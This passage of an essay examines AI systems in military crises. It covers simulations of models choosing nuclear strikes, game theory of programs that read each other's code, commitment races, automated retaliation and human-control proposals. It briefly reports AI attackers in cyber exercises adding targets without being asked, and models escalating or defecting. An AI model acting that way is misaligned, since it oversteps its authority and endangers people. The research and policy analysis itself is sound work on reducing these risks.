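Payne's condition for relying on such simulations is that researchers first compare the models with human reasoning. This matters less when the conflict is between AI systems, because a government can put copies of its own system, with the real instructions and tools, through a thousand simulated crises, which it cannot do with a president. It has to invent only the opponent and the situation.

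One clear case in simulation is enough to show that a failure exists. If a system recommends a nuclear strike when it is already winning, its owner knows that it can do so and can look for the cause. Many runs help to find rare failures, but even a long series of runs without a failure cannot rule them out.

A simulation that exaggerates aggression can still show which of two systems is more dangerous, provided it exaggerates both equally. Suppose it makes every system ten times as aggressive as in reality. If system X attacks in 40% of games and system Y in 10%, the true rates would be 4% and 1%, and Y would still be the safer choice. The comparison fails if the simulation distorts some systems more than others. In Touchent's game with evenly matched sides, the ranking depended on the language. Claude Sonnet launched slightly more often than DeepSeek in English (93% against 83%) but far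 less often in Japanese (17% against 93%).

A ranking of models is more convincing if it holds across such changes. In the nuclear benchmark, GLM chose nuclear options more often than any other model for eight of the nine countries. But a ranking for one kind of decision may not apply to another. GLM and Gemini were the most likely to refuse cooperation on arms control, yet only GLM was among the most forceful in a crisis.

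Simulations can show that a particular change affects a system, and usually in which direction. Researchers can alter one thing, such as a deadline, the country or the language, and keep everything else the same. The size of the effect may be quite different in a real crisis, just as the effect of using Japanese in Touchent's game depended on whether Alpha was winning or losing.

A simulation cannot show how likely a war is, however many times it runs. For some other uses of AI, researchers can check a simulation's forecasts against reality. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared a simulation's estimates of misbehaviour with what models did after their release. For eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed substantially, the simulation's estimate was more accurate than the previous real-world rate. No one can make such a comparison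 for wars between states that rely on advanced AI, because there have been none.

The probability of war also depends on things outside the simulation, including how often crises occur and whether leaders follow the system's advice. Suppose thousands of runs show that a system recommends an attack in 20% of crises. If leaders would follow that advice between 1% and 50% of the time, it would lead to an attack in 0.2% to 10% of crises. More runs would make the 20% more precise, but the estimated rate of attacks would still be uncertain by a factor of 50.

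## What could stop two evenly matched systems from escalating?

Rival governments can rarely prove to each other what they will do in a crisis. Two AI systems may be able to do so more easily, because one program can in principle read another's code before it acts. Game theorists have studied what programs could achieve this way, while arms control specialists have mostly proposed limits that owners could set on their systems.

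### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the first game between A and B, a side does better by attacking even if it is sure the other will hold back. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses these payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

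Defecting always earns a side 1 more than cooperating would. Both therefore defect and get 2 each, although both could have had 3.

Suppose each owner submits a program to play the game, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this version in 2004. If both owners submit a program that cooperates when the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, each owner gets 3. If one owner switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the owner who switched gets at most 2, so neither gains by switching. This pair of programs is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), writers had described the same program since 1984.

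A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile. Adding a comment to one side's code is enough to make the other defect (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016), and two rival governments are unlikely to write identical programs.

Later designs respond to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. One of them cooperates outright 5% of the time. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that. Two such programs always cooperate, because at some step in the chain of simulations (on average the 20th) one cooperates outright and the rest copy it. An owner who switched to a program that always defects would get 4 in 5% of games and 2 in the rest. That averages 2.1, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

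AI systems are much harder to read than these short programs. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can translate into rules. A rival could run a copy of the model instead, but in the nuclear benchmark, models often answered the same prompt differently. The rival would also need the model's secret instructions and proof that the disclosed system was the one controlling the weapons.

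Disclosure has a cost too, because the rival could practise against the system, as KataGo's attackers did.

### Making a clash cheaper

Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what two owners can do if they cannot predict how their systems will behave. In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each lets a delegate, which could be a commission or an AI system, decide whether to demand it or yield. By default the delegates back their demands with troops, so if both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

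| Delegates' choices | Payoffs with troops | Payoffs without troops |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only A demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

The owners can improve on the default as follows.

1. Both tell their delegates to send no troops. A delegate can still demand the desert, but only by sending the country's leader there.
2. Both tell their delegates to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war, at −3 each.
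3. The delegates now face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions. Whenever they would have started a war, two leaders now meet in a desert and nobody dies.

Each owner does at least as well as before in every case, which makes this a safe Pareto improvement. The owners do not need to know how likely war was. In the equilibrium where both delegates use the same strategy, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war would have come in one of every 16 disputes on average. Removing it raises each side's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

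Each owner has a reason to cheat. It could secretly tell its delegate that a clash was harmless, demand the desert every time, and average a payoff of 1.75. If it sent troops against an unarmed rival, it would get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make each side's instruction conditional on the other's, which requires each side to see the other's instruction.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that are easier to check than secret instructions to a delegate, because anyone who watches the game can see a breach. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If one side promised not to send troops into the desert, for example, a satellite could spot them there.

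*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that language models can follow such an arrangement. It tests a version that one side can adopt alone. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking your business unless you leave a market. You tell your AI agent to treat the rival burning the $100 as equally bad. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, but you lose nothing if it carries out the threat.

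In 101 such scenarios, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether models gave in to both kinds of threat equally often. Instructing the model to do so worked poorly. Training it on examples worked well, as did having it translate the harmless threat into the harmful one and then respond to the translation in a fresh conversation. The models were old, such as GPT-4, and each scenario involved a single decision. The overall approach also fails if the rival does not believe that the agent cares about burned money.

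### Should a system expect its copy to choose alike?

Two copies of one system that face the same prisoner's dilemma will probably make the same choice. Each copy can therefore expect a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. By this argument, each should cooperate, even if neither can read the other's code.

The objection is that a system's choice does not cause its copy's choice. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. The two choices usually match because of how the systems were built, and cooperating now will not change how they were built.

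Defenders of the argument reply that copies that accept it each get a payoff of 3, while copies that accept the objection each get 2. A critic can grant this and conclude only that a system that cooperates with its copies is good to own. That conclusion is still useful to owners, because they choose the design in advance. But an owner who knew that the rival's copy would cooperate could gain by secretly altering its own copy not to.

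Most of this debate concerns exact copies, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes. For systems that are merely similar, suppose that the other side makes the same choice with probability s. The average payoffs are then

Cooperate: 3s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 2s

Defect: 2s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 2s

Even someone who accepts the argument should cooperate only if s is above 75%. For copies in a real crisis, s may be lower because they have different information and aims. For example, the two Claude copies in Payne's game made very different threats on their last turn.

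### What did models do in repeated games?

Two rivals that expect to meet again have another reason to cooperate, since each can punish the other later. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Language models made about 32,000 decisions, playing against simple programs and one another.

Two players who both cooperated got 3 points each, and two who both defected got 1 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 5 and left the other with 0. After each round, the match had a fixed chance of ending, which the models were told. Each tournament had five phases, and successful players had more copies in the next phase.

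Suppose your opponent will cooperate until you defect and then defect for the rest of the match. If there is a 25% chance that the match will end after each round, it lasts four rounds on average. Cooperating throughout earns 12 points, while defecting throughout earns 5 + 3 = 8. If the chance is 75%, the average is 1.33 rounds, and defecting earns 5.33 points instead of 4. The two strategies earn the same at 50%.

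| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini adapted to the short matches, but GPT-4o mini did not and had died out by the third phase of the 75% tournament. By the fifth phase, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini, so 120 of the 276 matches were between two copies of Gemini. Since the overall cooperation rate was 2%, the copies must have defected against each other nearly every time, earning 1 point a round when they could have earned 3 by both cooperating. Their prompt included the history of the match but not the fact that they faced a copy.

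In a tournament dominated by language models, with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku all cooperated more than 92% of the time. That is encouraging for rivals who expect a long relationship, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models that newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-4o mini's steady cooperation is an especially poor guide to how its successors will behave, because GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive under deadlines in Payne's later crisis game.

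### The race to commit first

The ability to make believable promises also makes threats more believable. In the desert dispute, suppose A visibly locks its system into demanding the desert with troops. B can then yield and get 0, or fight and get −3, so it yields and A gets 2. But B has the same opportunity, and if both lock in their demands before either sees what the other has done, they go to war.

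*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls this a commitment race. It argues that such races endanger agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore, for example, whether a rival's past misbehaviour caused the present situation. A bully can exploit such an agent by committing first, because yielding then always has better expected consequences for the agent than resisting. The agent can protect itself by committing never to yield to bullies, but it has to do so before the bully commits.

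Matched strength makes a collision more likely. If one system is much faster, it commits first, and the slower one sees this and gives way. Two equally fast systems may both commit before either has time to check what the other is doing.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that readable code could make aggressive commitments more attractive as well as cooperative ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes one remedy, in which programs keep their initial demands but renegotiate if those demands clash, moving to an outcome that is better for both.

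The renegotiation rule needs careful design, because splitting any overlap between the two demands equally would encourage extreme demands. If both sides demand 60% of a prize, each gets 50%, but a side that raised its demand to 100% would get 70%.

It is unclear whether more capable systems would avoid the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could, but its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in April 2025. The author still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster. These ideas are theoretical, and the tournaments did not test them because the players could not bind themselves.

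### Automatic retaliation

Giving a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons is an extreme way for a government to bind itself. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Dead Hand. Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls Dead Hand fundamentally defensive and warns that a state could also use automation to support an invasion.

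*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested that possibility. British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

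The first survey covered 800 members of the public, and a later one 117 Members of Parliament. The table shows the effect of automating the threat. The MPs' figures for nuclear use and accidents come from an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*.

| | Public | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12 points | Up 0.6 points (not significant) |
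| Willingness to cross the line | Strong opposition rose from 11% to 20% | Support fell by 9 points |
| Estimated chance of a launch by mistake | Up 13 points | Up 1.6 points (not significant) |

A second survey of about 1,060 members of the public dropped the sentence saying who would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer significant.

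The MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat even though they thought it no more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found backing down easier to justify to voters. Most of the gain in credibility came from making the nuclear threat explicit. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34% after a vague warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat under Putin's control and 39% after an automated one.

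A threat that deters a rival more often can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose a rival has a 45% chance of crossing the line when a leader controls the weapons, and the leader would then launch 20% of the time, so the chance of nuclear use is 9%. If automation cuts the chance of crossing to 36% but the machine launches 90% of the time, the chance of nuclear use rises to 32%. Automation would reduce the risk only if the machine launched less than 25% of the time, and a machine that launched so rarely would be a weak threat.

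Mistakes add to the risk of escalation. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning on. A system that launched on such a warning would have started a war. Dead Hand would not have, because it required an actual explosion. The risk therefore depends heavily on what triggers the system. The surveys measured how likely people thought an accident was, which may be far from the real risk.

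Only one side automated its threat in this experiment. If both sides did, a mistaken launch by either could trigger the other's reply without a human decision. If each side had a 1% chance of launching by mistake in each crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over ten crises would be about 18%.

### What the owners can do

Owners can act without solving any of the problems of reading code or trusting copies. Four measures address different causes of escalation.

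| Measure | Cause it addresses | Can one side adopt it alone? | Can the rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the ability to retaliate | Fear of a successful first strike | Yes | Partly, since it can see some forces but not test the software behind them |
| Slow or cap automatic responses | Systems that overreact to each other | Yes, at some risk | Only by watching how the system responds |
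| Have people approve grave steps | Machine errors and unauthorised attacks | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | Accidents that look like attacks | No | It can test the channel, but not the truth of a message |

**Retaliation.** Protecting the ability to retaliate makes the next two measures safer, because a government that can still respond tomorrow loses little by waiting ten minutes. But this protection will not prevent a long exchange of smaller attacks, such as cyberattacks on companies, that neither side would answer with its most destructive weapons.

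In the earlier example, two sides that overestimated harm by 10% escalated even though each aimed to reply with 5% less. If both aimed for 10% less, each reply would be 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the last, and the exchange would slowly shrink. If only one side changed its aim, it would need to aim for just over 13% less, and its rival might take advantage of that restraint.

A cap on the size of any automatic response would also limit the damage from a single error. A government could exempt purely defensive actions, such as shooting down an incoming missile, and apply the delay and the cap to counterattacks. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no outside authority can impose these limits on both sides.

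**Human approval.** BOL News reports that in 2026, experts in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed requiring human approval for some attacks involving AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed similar rules, including a ban on AI systems deciding by themselves to use nuclear weapons. The safeguards would also cover energy, finance and health care.

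Instructing the AI system to follow such a rule may not be enough, since attackers in the earlier cyber exercises added targets without being asked. A government could also block the system's access to forbidden networks.

Governments also disagree about what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". The first usually means that a person approves each action, and the second that a person supervises and can intervene. Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on a definition, because otherwise both could claim to keep humans in control while giving their machines very different amounts of autonomy.

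Even if people keep control of the systems, they can still choose war. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* lists leaders who wrongly expected a quick victory, from Germany's in 1914 to Russia's in 2022, and warns that an advantage in AI could encourage the same mistake.

**Incident channels.** Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A message helps only if the other side has reason to believe it. Suppose an incident is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and a government always reports a real accident. If attackers falsely claim an accident 30% of the time, such a claim raises the chance that the incident was an accident from 50% to 77%. If attackers always make the claim, the chance stays at 50%. Pausing the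 system responsible or sharing its records would make the claim more convincing.

The channel also has to be faster than the exchange it is meant to stop. According to BOL News, experts doubt that the existing military channel between the two countries would work well in a fast crisis. If automated systems can escalate a thousandfold in 38 seconds, a telephone call won't help unless the systems also have delays or caps.

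In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump is not known to have withdrawn from this understanding, according to Lawfare. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Britain and France have made similar commitments but Russia has not.

BOL News reported that neither Washington nor Beijing had formally adopted the experts' newer proposals. According to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, which is close to what Jiang proposed. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so it is unclear what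 "involved" would require.
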